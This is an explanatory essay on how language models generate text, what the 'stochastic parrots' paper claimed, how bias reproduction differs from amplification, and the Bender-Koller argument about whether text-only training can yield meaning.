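# Are large language models "stochastic parrots", and do they amplify bias?

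## How does a language model produce text, and what does "bias" mean here?

Four researchers coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings pieces of text together by probability, without reference to what they mean. They were describing large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they warned that these models amplify the biases in their training text. Whether either claim is true depends on how a language model produces text. The second also depends on what counts as a bias, and people use that word for at least four different things.

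A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next item. The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". In its simplified example, which has only four candidates for the next word, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The items are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, because English makes up so much of the training text. Text in other languages breaks into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens.

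To turn probabilities into text, the program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and computes new probabilities for the longer text. If it draws "all", for example, the probability that the next token is "the" is 0.77. The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. A chatbot produces its answer the same way, by continuing a text that begins with the user's question. An agent, which is a model that can call a search engine or another program, also produces its actions this way, because the commands are among the tokens it can produce.

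In practice developers adjust the odds before the draw. The same authors explain why in *Large Language Models*: always taking the likeliest token makes for generic, repetitive text, while drawing from the raw probabilities lets in too many oddities, since the rare tokens add up. The usual compromise is a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. The model first computes a score $u_i$ for each token, and the program turns scores into probabilities with

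$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change, so "all" stays at 0.44. Its probability rises to 0.59 at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$. A setting that someone chooses after training can therefore make the most likely option nearly the only one, which will matter for bias.

### A language model built by hand

The simplest language model needs no neural network, only counting. A bigram model looks at one word and asks which words followed it in the training text, and how often. The recipe, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give it in *N-gram Language Models*, is a single division, where $C$ stands for a count:

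$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{current}) = \frac{C(\text{current, next})}{C(\text{current})}$$

Suppose the entire training text is four sentences:

- The doctor said he was tired.
- The doctor said he was late.
- The nurse said she was busy.
- The nurse thanked the doctor.

Counting the pairs, and treating the start and end of a sentence as if they were words, gives the whole model:

| Current word | What follows it |
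|---|---|
| (start) | the: always |
| the | doctor: 3 of 5; nurse: 2 of 5 |
| doctor | said: 2 of 3; (end): 1 of 3 |
| nurse | said: 1 of 2; thanked: 1 of 2 |
| said | he: 2 of 3; she: 1 of 3 |
| he, she | was: always |
| was | tired, late, busy: 1 of 3 each |
| thanked | the: always |
| tired, late, busy | (end): always |

In one run of the loop, the start gives "the", and the next words drawn are "nurse" (2/5), "said" (1/2), "he" (2/3), "was" and "busy" (1/3), followed by the end. The result, "The nurse said he was busy", is not one of the four sentences. Its probability is 2/5 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/45, or a bit over 4%. It is good English and could well be true of some nurse, but it comes only from a table of word pairs. The same table can also produce "The nurse thanked the nurse thanked the doctor", with probability 1/125.

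This table is almost purely a stochastic parrot, yet it still produces new sentences. Novelty alone is therefore weak evidence that a system does more than recombine text it has seen.

The table also gives "The doctor thanked the nurse" a probability of zero, because "doctor thanked" never occurs in the four sentences. More text helps, but any finite text leaves out many acceptable word sequences. Using more than one preceding word doesn't solve this problem. It makes the output more fluent, but partly by copying the source text. Jurafsky and Martin show sentences generated from tables built on Shakespeare's works. With one word of context, the sentences are coherent only in patches. With three words of context, the output starts to copy Shakespeare, and one sample, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. The works contain about 885,000 words, while there are some $7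 \times 10^{17}$ possible four-word sequences, so the table has only six continuations for "It cannot be".

### What a neural network changes

A neural network replaces the table with a calculation. Each token becomes a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network combines the embeddings of all the preceding text, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. Training sets the parameters, including the embeddings.

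This helps a model handle sentences that are missing from the training text. Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, reported that an unseen sentence gets a high probability if its words resemble the words of a sentence in the training text. Their network clearly beat the best three-word tables of the day on two collections of text. In the hospital example, "doctor" and "nurse" appear near similar words, so training would tend to give them similar embeddings. The model would then shift some of the probability of "The nurse thanked" to "The doctor thanked", which would no longer have a probability of zero.

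The two also differ in scale. The bigram table uses one word of context, while a current model can use hundreds of thousands of tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

From the outside, though, the two systems do the same job. Each takes in text and produces probabilities, and a program draws from them. So a large language model does "just predict the next token", but that describes its output without specifying what kind of calculation produces it. The dispute over parrots is mostly about that calculation, so the description settles very little.

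### What each stage of training rewards

Developers train current models in stages, and the stages reward different things. Jurafsky and Martin list four.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and have the model predict it token by token. After each prediction, the training program computes a penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "all", the penalty is 0.82 if the model gave it a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if the model gave it 0.08. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the penalty would be smaller next time. Truth and helpfulness affect the penalty only so far as they help to predict what people wrote. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of blanks that a model must fill to do well, including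 "The square root of 4 is [2]" and "The professor said that [he]". The penalty is calculated the same way whether the model is learning arithmetic, as in the first example, or a stereotype, as in the second.

This stage produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model from OpenAI replied with a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation of the text, since lists of such requests exist.

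Instruction tuning deals with this. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses, then continue training the model with the same next-token penalty, now counted only on the response. The closer the model's predictions are to the sample responses, the lower the penalty.

In preference training, the next stage, a judge (a person or another model) compares two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one likelier and the rejected one less likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate "reward model" on such comparisons, so that it can score new answers the way the judges would. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the goal of this kind of training as

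$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[R(x)]$$

In other words, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the answers $x$ the model produces earn the highest average reward $R$. Pretraining pulls the model toward particular text that somebody wrote, whereas this training pulls it toward whatever the judge approves of, which may not be accurate. In one comparison that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The winning answer falsely claims that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies", and it won because the alternative was just "Yes".

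The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The goal has the same form, but a program supplies the reward, for instance by comparing a result with a reference answer or running code against tests. A correct solution earns the reward whether or not it resembles anything a person has written. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, it can strengthen only the attempts that a model already makes occasionally. The training also depends on the quality of the checks, some of which test only form, such as length or the presence of a keyword. One sample prompt asks whether the moon landing was government propaganda, and the check accepts both "My answer is yes" and "My answer is no".

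In practice, training doesn't always follow these four steps in order. *What Broke & Why* notes that developers who train models for reasoning or agent work often skip preference training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers going back and forth between the later techniques and testing until a model meets their specifications. In the evidence, "a language model" may therefore mean a base model or a finished assistant, and a result about one may not hold for the other.

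### Four things people call bias

*Justice After Identity* (2026) counts seven uses of "bias" in writing on language technology, from statistical error to political disagreement, and observes that they "do not share one cause or one remedy". This section distinguishes four of them.

Some bias is in the data before anyone trains a model, because the sample of writers is skewed. People in the United States and other rich countries wrote a disproportionate share of the training text. Cleaning the data can make the skew worse, because the filters that remove abusive text often flag harmless text in African American English. Even a plain bigram table reflects its sources. In one that Jurafsky and Martin built from questions put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley, California, "chinese" follows "want" about six times as often as "english" does, which reflects what those diners wanted to eat rather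 than a property of the English language.

A stereotyped association links a social group with a trait or role. In a language model, it is a shift in probabilities, such as making "he" more likely after "The professor said that". *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which presents a Spanish and a Catalan bias test, uses a narrower definition that counts only negative beliefs about a group as stereotyping, which would exclude the professor example.

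A model treats people unequally if, for example, it rates one group's job applications lower or works less well for some users. Jurafsky and Martin cite a 2024 finding that language models were likely to discriminate against people merely for using a dialect such as African American English. Researchers often call a harm "allocational" when it affects resources or opportunities and "representational" when it lies in how text portrays a group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the allocational kind "a direct consequence" of the representational kind. That seems too strong, because a model could link nursing with women and still rate male and female applicants equally, or pass every test for stereotypes and still rate them differently. Researchers need to measure in each case whether one kind of harm leads to the other.

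A model can have a political or cultural slant without relying on stereotypes. *Justice After Identity* suggests that a model that always appeals to rights, tolerance and harm reduction may reflect a recognisable moral outlook, perhaps cosmopolitan liberalism. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, notes that "bias" originally meant only a slant, and likens bias in that sense to having an opinion. Calling a slant a fault requires a further argument about what position the model ought to take.

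### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

A model reproduces a bias when the bias is as strong in its output as in its training data, and amplifies it when the bias is stronger in the output. The idea comes largely from research on image recognition. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that amplifies bias as one that makes certain predictions for some groups "at a higher rate" than the training statistics would suggest.

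Sampling from the hospital table can either reproduce the bias in the training text or amplify it. In the training text, "said" is followed by "he" two-thirds of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces that share. At temperature 0.5 the share rises to 80%, and always choosing the most likely word raises it to 100%. The training text and the table are the same in all three cases.

But that result is for the overall share of "he". It reverses if we measure the link between occupation and pronoun instead. In the training text, the one nurse who speaks is "she". The table's probabilities after "said" don't depend on any earlier word, so at temperature 1 it gives a nurse "he" two times out of three, the same as a doctor. The model has reproduced the overall imbalance but removed the stereotype. Whether it "amplifies gender bias" therefore depends on which quantity we measure.

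Measuring bias also requires choosing a baseline. Suppose a model writes "he" for 80% of doctors. If its training text also uses "he" for 80% of doctors, the model reproduces a bias, and if the text does so for 70%, the model amplifies one. The model's figure is also 30 points above an equal split, and 25 points above the real share in a country where 55% of doctors are men. All four statements can be correct, and a journalist could call any of them "bias" in a headline.

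Strictly speaking, amplification is measured against the training data, so it does not show whether those data were fair. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, notes that removing amplification only returns a model to the level of bias in its data. Some researchers use other baselines. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) compares a model's output with the correct labels in the test data, to separate the model's effect from that of the data behind it. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) suggests treating bias as the gap between what a system does and what it ideally would do, which at least requires critics to state the ideal.

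The developers of the best-known chatbots do not publish the training text, so an outsider who wants to show that such a model amplifies a stereotype usually has to estimate the training-data baseline that the claim depends on.

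## What did the "stochastic parrots" paper claim?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the phrase, is mostly about size and asks whether language models can be too big. Developers were enlarging them very quickly at the time. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, and its Switch-C had almost 1.6 trillion by early 2021. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, where Angelina McMillan-Major was her student. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. The four ran no experiments, and most of the paper's evidence comes from the work it cites. Weil's *You Are Not a Parrot* (2023), a magazine profile of Bender, describes the paper as a synthesis of criticisms that Bender and others had already made.

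"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines a language model as any system "trained on string prediction tasks", including models like BERT, which predict a token from the text on both sides of it. The definition deliberately covers both a table of word pairs and GPT-3. Bender and her co-authors think the old and new systems differ in how much data they use and how much influence they can have. The paper came out more than a year before ChatGPT, and its definition doesn't cover instruction tuning or preference training.

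The paper's famous sentence, about halfway through, describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it observed in training. It does so using "probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". "Forms" here are strings of letters or words, as opposed to what those strings are about.

This was partly a forecast. In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls thinking that this part of the paper was "on thin ice", because in late 2020 most language models were components of other systems. A transcription program, for example, uses one to choose among the word sequences that could match a sound. The information comes from the speaker, and the model only helps to recover it. OpenAI had started using GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write text from scratch,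 and the four warned about what would happen if that became common.

### Why more web text doesn't mean more viewpoints

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web doesn't represent everybody, because each step between going online and having one's writing included in a training set leaves some people out.

Internet users are younger and more often from rich countries than people in general, and the sites that developers rely on for training data have an even narrower range of users. OpenAI built GPT-2's training set from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's contributors, between 8.8% and 15% were women or girls.

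Harassment then drives some people away. The paper cites a study documenting several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but left the accounts that sent the threats up. Other people write in places that a web crawler is less likely to find. For instance, older people in the US and UK have discussed age discrimination on their own blogs, but a crawler can easily miss a blog with few links to and from other pages.

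Filtering the training data removes more text. To clean the web text for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a program to pick out pages resembling Wikipedia, books and the pages that Reddit users link to. Nobody measured what else it removed. The dataset behind Switch-C leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 banned words, most of them related to sex and a few of them racial slurs or white supremacist terms. This probably does remove pornography and some hate speech. But one of the words is "twink", so the filter also removes pages that gay men write for each other, including pages that reclaim slurs or describe gay people favourably.

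Even a representative sample of text would go out of date, a problem the paper calls "value-lock". Social movements work partly by changing how people talk, but a trained model keeps the language in use when its developers collected the training text. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and went back to write up older cases. A model trained before then would have learned from the earlier, less complete coverage. Movements that the press ignores may never get into the data. The four authors doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. They thought extra training on newer text might help if that text was chosen carefully.

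This is a good case that web text comes from a skewed sample of people. But Bender and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in English training data than among the public. The evidence for that is thinner. We can't work out how many Reddit users are misogynists from the fact that two-thirds of them are men, and the paper has no figure for how common any of these views is, either in the data or in the population. The nearest thing is a count by Gehman and colleagues, who found 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums and 272,000 from unreliable news sites in GPT-2's training data. That count shows the data contained a lot of bad material, but not that such material was more common there than the public's views would predict.

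The paper recommended collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document. Otherwise developers build up what it calls "documentation debt", with datasets too large to document afterwards. Developers instead collected more text than they could document.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to large models on environmental grounds. It cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. The paper argues that the environmental harm falls mainly on people who benefit least from such models.

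### The dispute at Google

Many people first heard of the paper because of a fight over it. According to Weil, Google approved the paper, then changed its mind and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response to the criticisms, and that a vice president then asked her to confirm that she had either retracted the paper or removed the names. Gebru set conditions for staying at the company. She also wrote to an internal email list accusing Google of giving only lip service to diversity, as Kahn reports in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020). On 2 December 2020 she announced that Google had forced her out.

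Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands. In an email quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google." Gebru said "I hadn't resigned" in Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*. She says she had asked to discuss a last date after her holiday, and Google dismissed her over the email to the list. In both accounts, she had raised the possibility of leaving and Google chose the date.

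Mitchell lost her job in February 2021. The title page lists her as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", which she meant as a reference to the authors who had been erased. Bender's slides for *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022) also credit Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as contributors, though they aren't on that page.

Dean's stated objection was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on saving energy and reducing bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of that work. The published version covers smaller models and energy measurement in some detail but has little on reducing bias in an existing model, so Dean's objection was partly justified. It was still an unusual reason for Google to block a paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher,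 said the company had only ever checked his submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review.

### Five claims in one phrase

The parrot sentence and the pages around it contain at least five claims:

- Language models recombine text they have seen.
- They have no model of the world.
- Their text has no meaning or communicative intent behind it.
- They amplify the biases in their training data.
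- Readers supply the meaning that the text lacks.

It is possible to accept one of these claims and reject another, though people tend to accept or reject them all together. The hospital word-pair table shows that a system can recombine text without amplifying a stereotype. A system can also have a model of something without intending to communicate, as a chess program does when it keeps track of the board.

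The paper supports its claim that language models recombine their training text mainly with its definition of a language model. But that definition, like "just predict the next token", doesn't specify how a model calculates its predictions. "Stitching together" literally describes what a word-pair table does, but it is an assertion about GPT-3, since the paper doesn't compare the model's output with its training text. The paper does cite one direct finding, that researchers extracted people's personal information from a language model and that larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. This is good evidence that models store some of their training text, but it doesn't show whether the rest of what they write also consists of stored pieces.

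Bender and colleagues write, in only a few words, that text from a language model isn't grounded in "any model of the world". Their reason is that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They also deny that the text is grounded in a model of the reader's state of mind, and the reason might support that claim. It is much less clear why it would stop a language model from representing where cities are, or which pieces are on a chessboard.

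The paper cites related experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding and showed that models had been relying on them. This explains how those models passed those tests, but leaves open what else they had learned. The paper also mentions "BERTology", the study of what models like BERT learn about the structure of language, but doesn't use its results to settle that question.

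The claim about meaning rests on an argument, not an experiment, from a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. The paper is best known for its thought experiment about an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. A language pairs forms with meanings, and the paper argues that language models have no access to meaning because they train only on forms.

The 2021 paper adds in a footnote that one test for communicative intent is whether the system, or the organisation running it, "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced". This is an odd test for a property of a model, because the answer depends on institutions. A company could go some way toward passing it without changing the model, by accepting legal liability for everything its chatbot wrote.

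The paper cites a lot of research on bias, but little of it supports the claim that models amplify bias. There was already good evidence that models pick up biases. One study found that BERT associated mentions of disabled people with more negative words. Others found that models were more biased against people in two marginalised groups at once than the two separate biases would predict. These studies didn't compare models with their training data, so they don't show amplification.

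The key sentence predicts that models will "reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input". It cites Gehman and colleagues, who, as the paper describes their work, found that models like GPT-3 can write highly toxic sentences even after a harmless prompt. Showing that this is amplification would require knowing how often such sentences follow similar passages in the training text, and the paper doesn't give that figure. Automatic toxicity scores can also be unreliable evidence for the claim because, as the paper itself warns, the software may rate a sentence as more toxic merely for mentioning a marginalised group.

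The paper also uses "amplify" in a second sense, which is easier to defend. People publish what a model writes, readers pick up stereotypes from it or find their existing ones confirmed, and developers train the next model on the same text. This can increase the amount of biased text even if every model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data.

The claim about readers draws on research into conversation. People understand each other by forming a picture of what the speaker believes and intends, and they do the same with text from strangers. Bender and colleagues infer that fluent text triggers this habit whether or not a person wrote it. They show GPT-3 answering a question about the leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, with a long, confidently worded career history.

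In their most serious example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated the "good morning" in his Arabic post as "attack them" in Hebrew. The software lost his meaning, but the fluent result looked like his own words. Later events fit the warning too. In 2022, when people began to believe that a Google chatbot was sentient, Gebru and Mitchell wrote an article saying they had foreseen this. Hot Air's *We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022) excerpts that article.

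This seems to me the best supported of the five, as far as it concerns readers.

But people also read intentions into each other's words, and are usually right. The habit therefore doesn't show whether a model's text has meaning, and the claim that meaning is "missing" depends on the argument about form.

### What Bender means by it, and what others mean

The phrase "stochastic parrot" soon spread beyond the paper, and the American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. The paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2025. Bender is still correcting people about the phrase, and her *Media* page lists an IEEE Spectrum interview from 30 June 2026 titled "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'".

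In the 2025 interview, Bender says that the noun "parrot" was misleading, because real parrots "undoubtedly have inner lives of some kind". The better source for the metaphor is the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat something without understanding it. One interviewer objected that models produce new text instead of repeating old text. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" covers this, because the output is random, in line with the learned probabilities, so the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". She also doesn't regard the phrase as an insult. She says it is "just a description" of something with no inner life when applied to a language model, though it would be dehumanising to say it of a person.

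Bender also uses the phrase "stochastic parrots" more narrowly than most people do. Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, applies it to large language models "run as text synthesis machines", which would exclude a model that only ranks guesses inside a transcription program. The phrase is also not a judgment of AI in general. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the label "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies, such as chess programs and systems that predict protein shapes.

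Others read the phrase as the stronger claim that models can only rehash their training data and so can't reason or produce anything really new. According to Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, the phrase spread particularly among people who wanted to play down what ChatGPT and similar systems could do. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, describe a strand of criticism that uses the metaphor to "puncture hype". They think this criticism misses the point, which for them is "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost".

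The two readings need different evidence. A single correct proof that is neither in the training data nor pieced together from proofs in it would refute the claim that models only rehash. Bender's position would survive, because she can answer that a new sequence of forms is still only form.

The 2021 paper makes a claim about performance as well as meaning. It holds that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but it doesn't specify in advance which tasks those are. If we decide after each success that form could handle the task, no result could count against the claim.

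In the interview Bender goes further and says that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance". This is wrong in the ordinary sense of "chance", because when people usually write the correct answer, as with the square root of 4, training makes that answer more likely. She may mean only that nothing in the system aims at the truth, which is a different claim and harder to test.

The best-known reply came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On 4 December 2022, four days after ChatGPT's release, he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people who say this want so badly for the models to be intelligent that they lower their view of themselves to match. In the 2024 article, Bender explains that she has since decided not to have conversations with anyone who won't take her humanity as a starting point. In 2025 she argued that people who hear or read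 a language they know always take in form and meaning together, while a language model gets only the form.

If "stochastic parrot" means a system that works without reference to meaning, Altman's tweet is false of anyone who means what they say. He may have been making a different point, that human thought is also largely prediction, and Bender's replies don't refute that. If he is right, a system can work by prediction and still mean something, so showing that a language model predicts the next token is not enough to show that it is a parrot.

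## Can a system trained only on text learn meaning?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. Their paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), supplies the reasoning behind the words "without any reference to meaning" in the parrot paper a year later. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) traces the debate to a blog post and a reply, which set off a long argument on Twitter in 2018. Bender and Koller then set out their side in full in their paper, which won a prize at a leading conference in the field.

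### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Form is everything about language that someone can observe, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or sounds.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate.
3. A language model's training data contains only forms.
4. No learner can work out a relation from examples of only one side of it.

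It follows that a language model can't learn meaning from its training.

The definition of meaning has a mathematical version. If $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, then meaning is a set of pairs:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

When someone says "It's cold in here" to get a friend to shut the window, the pair consists of those words and that intention. The friend understands the speaker by working out the intention from the words. It helps that the words conventionally mean something about temperature in any conversation, which Bender and Koller call their "standing meaning". But standing meaning also links words to something outside language, so a collection of forms leaves it out too.

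They conclude that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If they are right, neither more text nor a larger network would help. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes later papers for citing the argument as if it had exposed a fault in particular models that better training might fix. It also notes that the argument is convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all.

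It was fair to describe GPT-2 as trained only on text, and Bender and Koller can define form and meaning as they like for the sake of argument. But they need to defend their claim that linguistic form reveals nothing useful about what speakers intend to communicate, and they do so with thought experiments.

### An octopus and some Java code

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

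This works for small talk. One day A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" because B has often said such things. A takes this as praise from someone who understood the design. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to fight it off with them. A stock reply is no use here, so the octopus gives itself away if A survives long enough to notice.

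The story makes two separate claims, that the octopus doesn't understand the messages and that A would eventually find this out. Only the second is a prediction, and it has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so in their retelling the islanders might never notice.

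Bender and Koller have a partial excuse, because the octopus overheard only two people chatting, whereas a chatbot's developers trained it on a large share of the web, including plenty of text about bears. But they meant the argument to hold for any amount of text. If they now say that the octopus wouldn't understand even if nobody ever caught it, the bear example no longer supports their argument, which then rests only on an intuition about octopuses. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) questions even that intuition, on the grounds that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already have some idea of what communication is.

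Bender and Koller's example about computer code is cleaner because it doesn't depend on an argument about minds. What a program does when it runs is a matter of fact. Suppose a system is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no access to a compiler, a running program or any sample inputs and outputs. It is then asked to run a program and report the result. Bender and Koller say that it couldn't, because it has no way to learn what code does from the code alone.

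The example also has a weakness, which Bender and Koller discuss. Code may include tests, such as a line asserting that the square of 3 equals 9. Since programmers usually write tests they expect to pass, the text reveals some of what the code does.

Both stories have well-known precedents. John Searle (1980) imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. Searle argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, so his argument also applies to a computer with cameras and arms, while Bender and Koller's doesn't. Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem" (1990) is closer to theirs. Harnad asks whether someone who knows no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting some of the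 symbols to what the senses take in.

### How much can a learner get from assertions?

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much those giveaways in the text are worth. They assume a learner with something better than a pile of text. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the right answer. If $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ is the value of expression $e$ when the text around it is $\kappa$, the answers follow the rule

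$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The learner can make any finite number of queries about an expression, and must then produce a representation of it. The learner succeeds if another program, which sees the representations but can't make queries, can always use them to determine whether two expressions have the same value in a given context.

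If each expression keeps the same value wherever it can occur, the learner succeeds with a simple method. Take a language that contains only sums. To represent "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+2", and stops at the first match, perhaps "4". The search always ends, because "2+2" is itself on the list. The learner then uses the position of the matching string to represent "2+2". "3+1" gets the same number because it has the same value, while "3+2" gets a different one.

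Now take a language in which a program prints whether $n < M$. The value of $n$ appears in the program, but the value of $M$, which could be any whole number or infinity, appears in no text. The learner needs to know when "$n < M$" has the same value as "True". If $M$ is infinite, the answer is yes for every $n$, but the learner has to stop asking at some point, say after $n = 1{,}000$. If $M$ were 1,001, it would have received the same answers and produced the same representation. At $n = 1{,}001$ the comparison is true in the first language and false in the second, so the representation must be wrong for one of them. The same problem arises however many questions the learner asks, because $M$ could be just above the largest $n$ it tried.

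The proof is valid, but it is less of a problem for language models than it sounds. Someone who could run the programs on a computer but not look up $M$ would get the same yeses and face the same problem. The learner fails because its evidence is finite, and evidence from the world is finite too. The standard is also strict, since a single mistake anywhere counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions.

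They say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder. The value of "that", for instance, can depend on what a speaker is pointing at. The proof also covers only statements of equality, and real text contains much more.

The positive result also has limits. A system that assigns "2+2" and "4" the same number can identify them as equivalent, but nothing in that assignment connects them to four apples. Merrill and colleagues agree that if meaning consists in referring to things in the world, a system without grounding doesn't have it. They disprove only the claim that form reveals nothing about meaning.

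### Is meaning in the relations between concepts?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that knowing what expressions mean is mostly knowing how they relate to each other. They accuse Bender and Koller of assuming, without argument, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" means something even though there can't be one, and that anyone can understand "aphid-sized accordion" on first hearing.

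The same problem arises with words for ordinary objects. A postage stamp is usually a small piece of sticky paper, but a country could issue glass stamps or stamps that exist only online, and ants could use pheromones as stamps. People would recognise all of these as stamps even if they had never thought of them before, so knowing the word can't consist of knowing a list of the things it refers to. According to Piantadosi and Hill, people know the role a stamp plays, in which someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter, and the letter gets delivered. The meaning of "stamp" depends on its relations to "pay", "letter" and "deliver". Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory.

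On this theory, a model could learn a good deal from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite a mathematical result that a series of measurements of one quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions. Whether a language model does anything similar depends on how its internal states relate to each other, which cannot be determined in advance from its training data or training goal.

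Their reply about intentions is that if a model's words come from an internal state with the right conceptual role, the model intends those words in at least one sense. Whether it also means to achieve something by producing them depends on whether it plans, and in 2022 they thought it probably did.

An obvious objection is that the octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill accept that it lacks part of the concept, just as people who didn't know that water is H₂O lacked part of theirs, but they treat reference as one optional part among many. This is persuasive for "justice" but much less so for "coconut", because being able to tell which things are coconuts is most of what people want from the word. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that even theories that base meaning on inferences between sentences require some initial interaction with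 the world.

There is also the problem of connecting words to the things they refer to. A system could learn exactly how similar every colour word is to every other and still not know which word goes with which colour. Reading that blood is red wouldn't solve this, because "blood" is another word. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that text contains "implicit grounding", because the patterns models learn from text resemble those other models learn from images and sound. That resemblance is good evidence that text carries the structure of the world, but it doesn't show that a model trained only on text has any way to match its patterns to the ones from images and sound.

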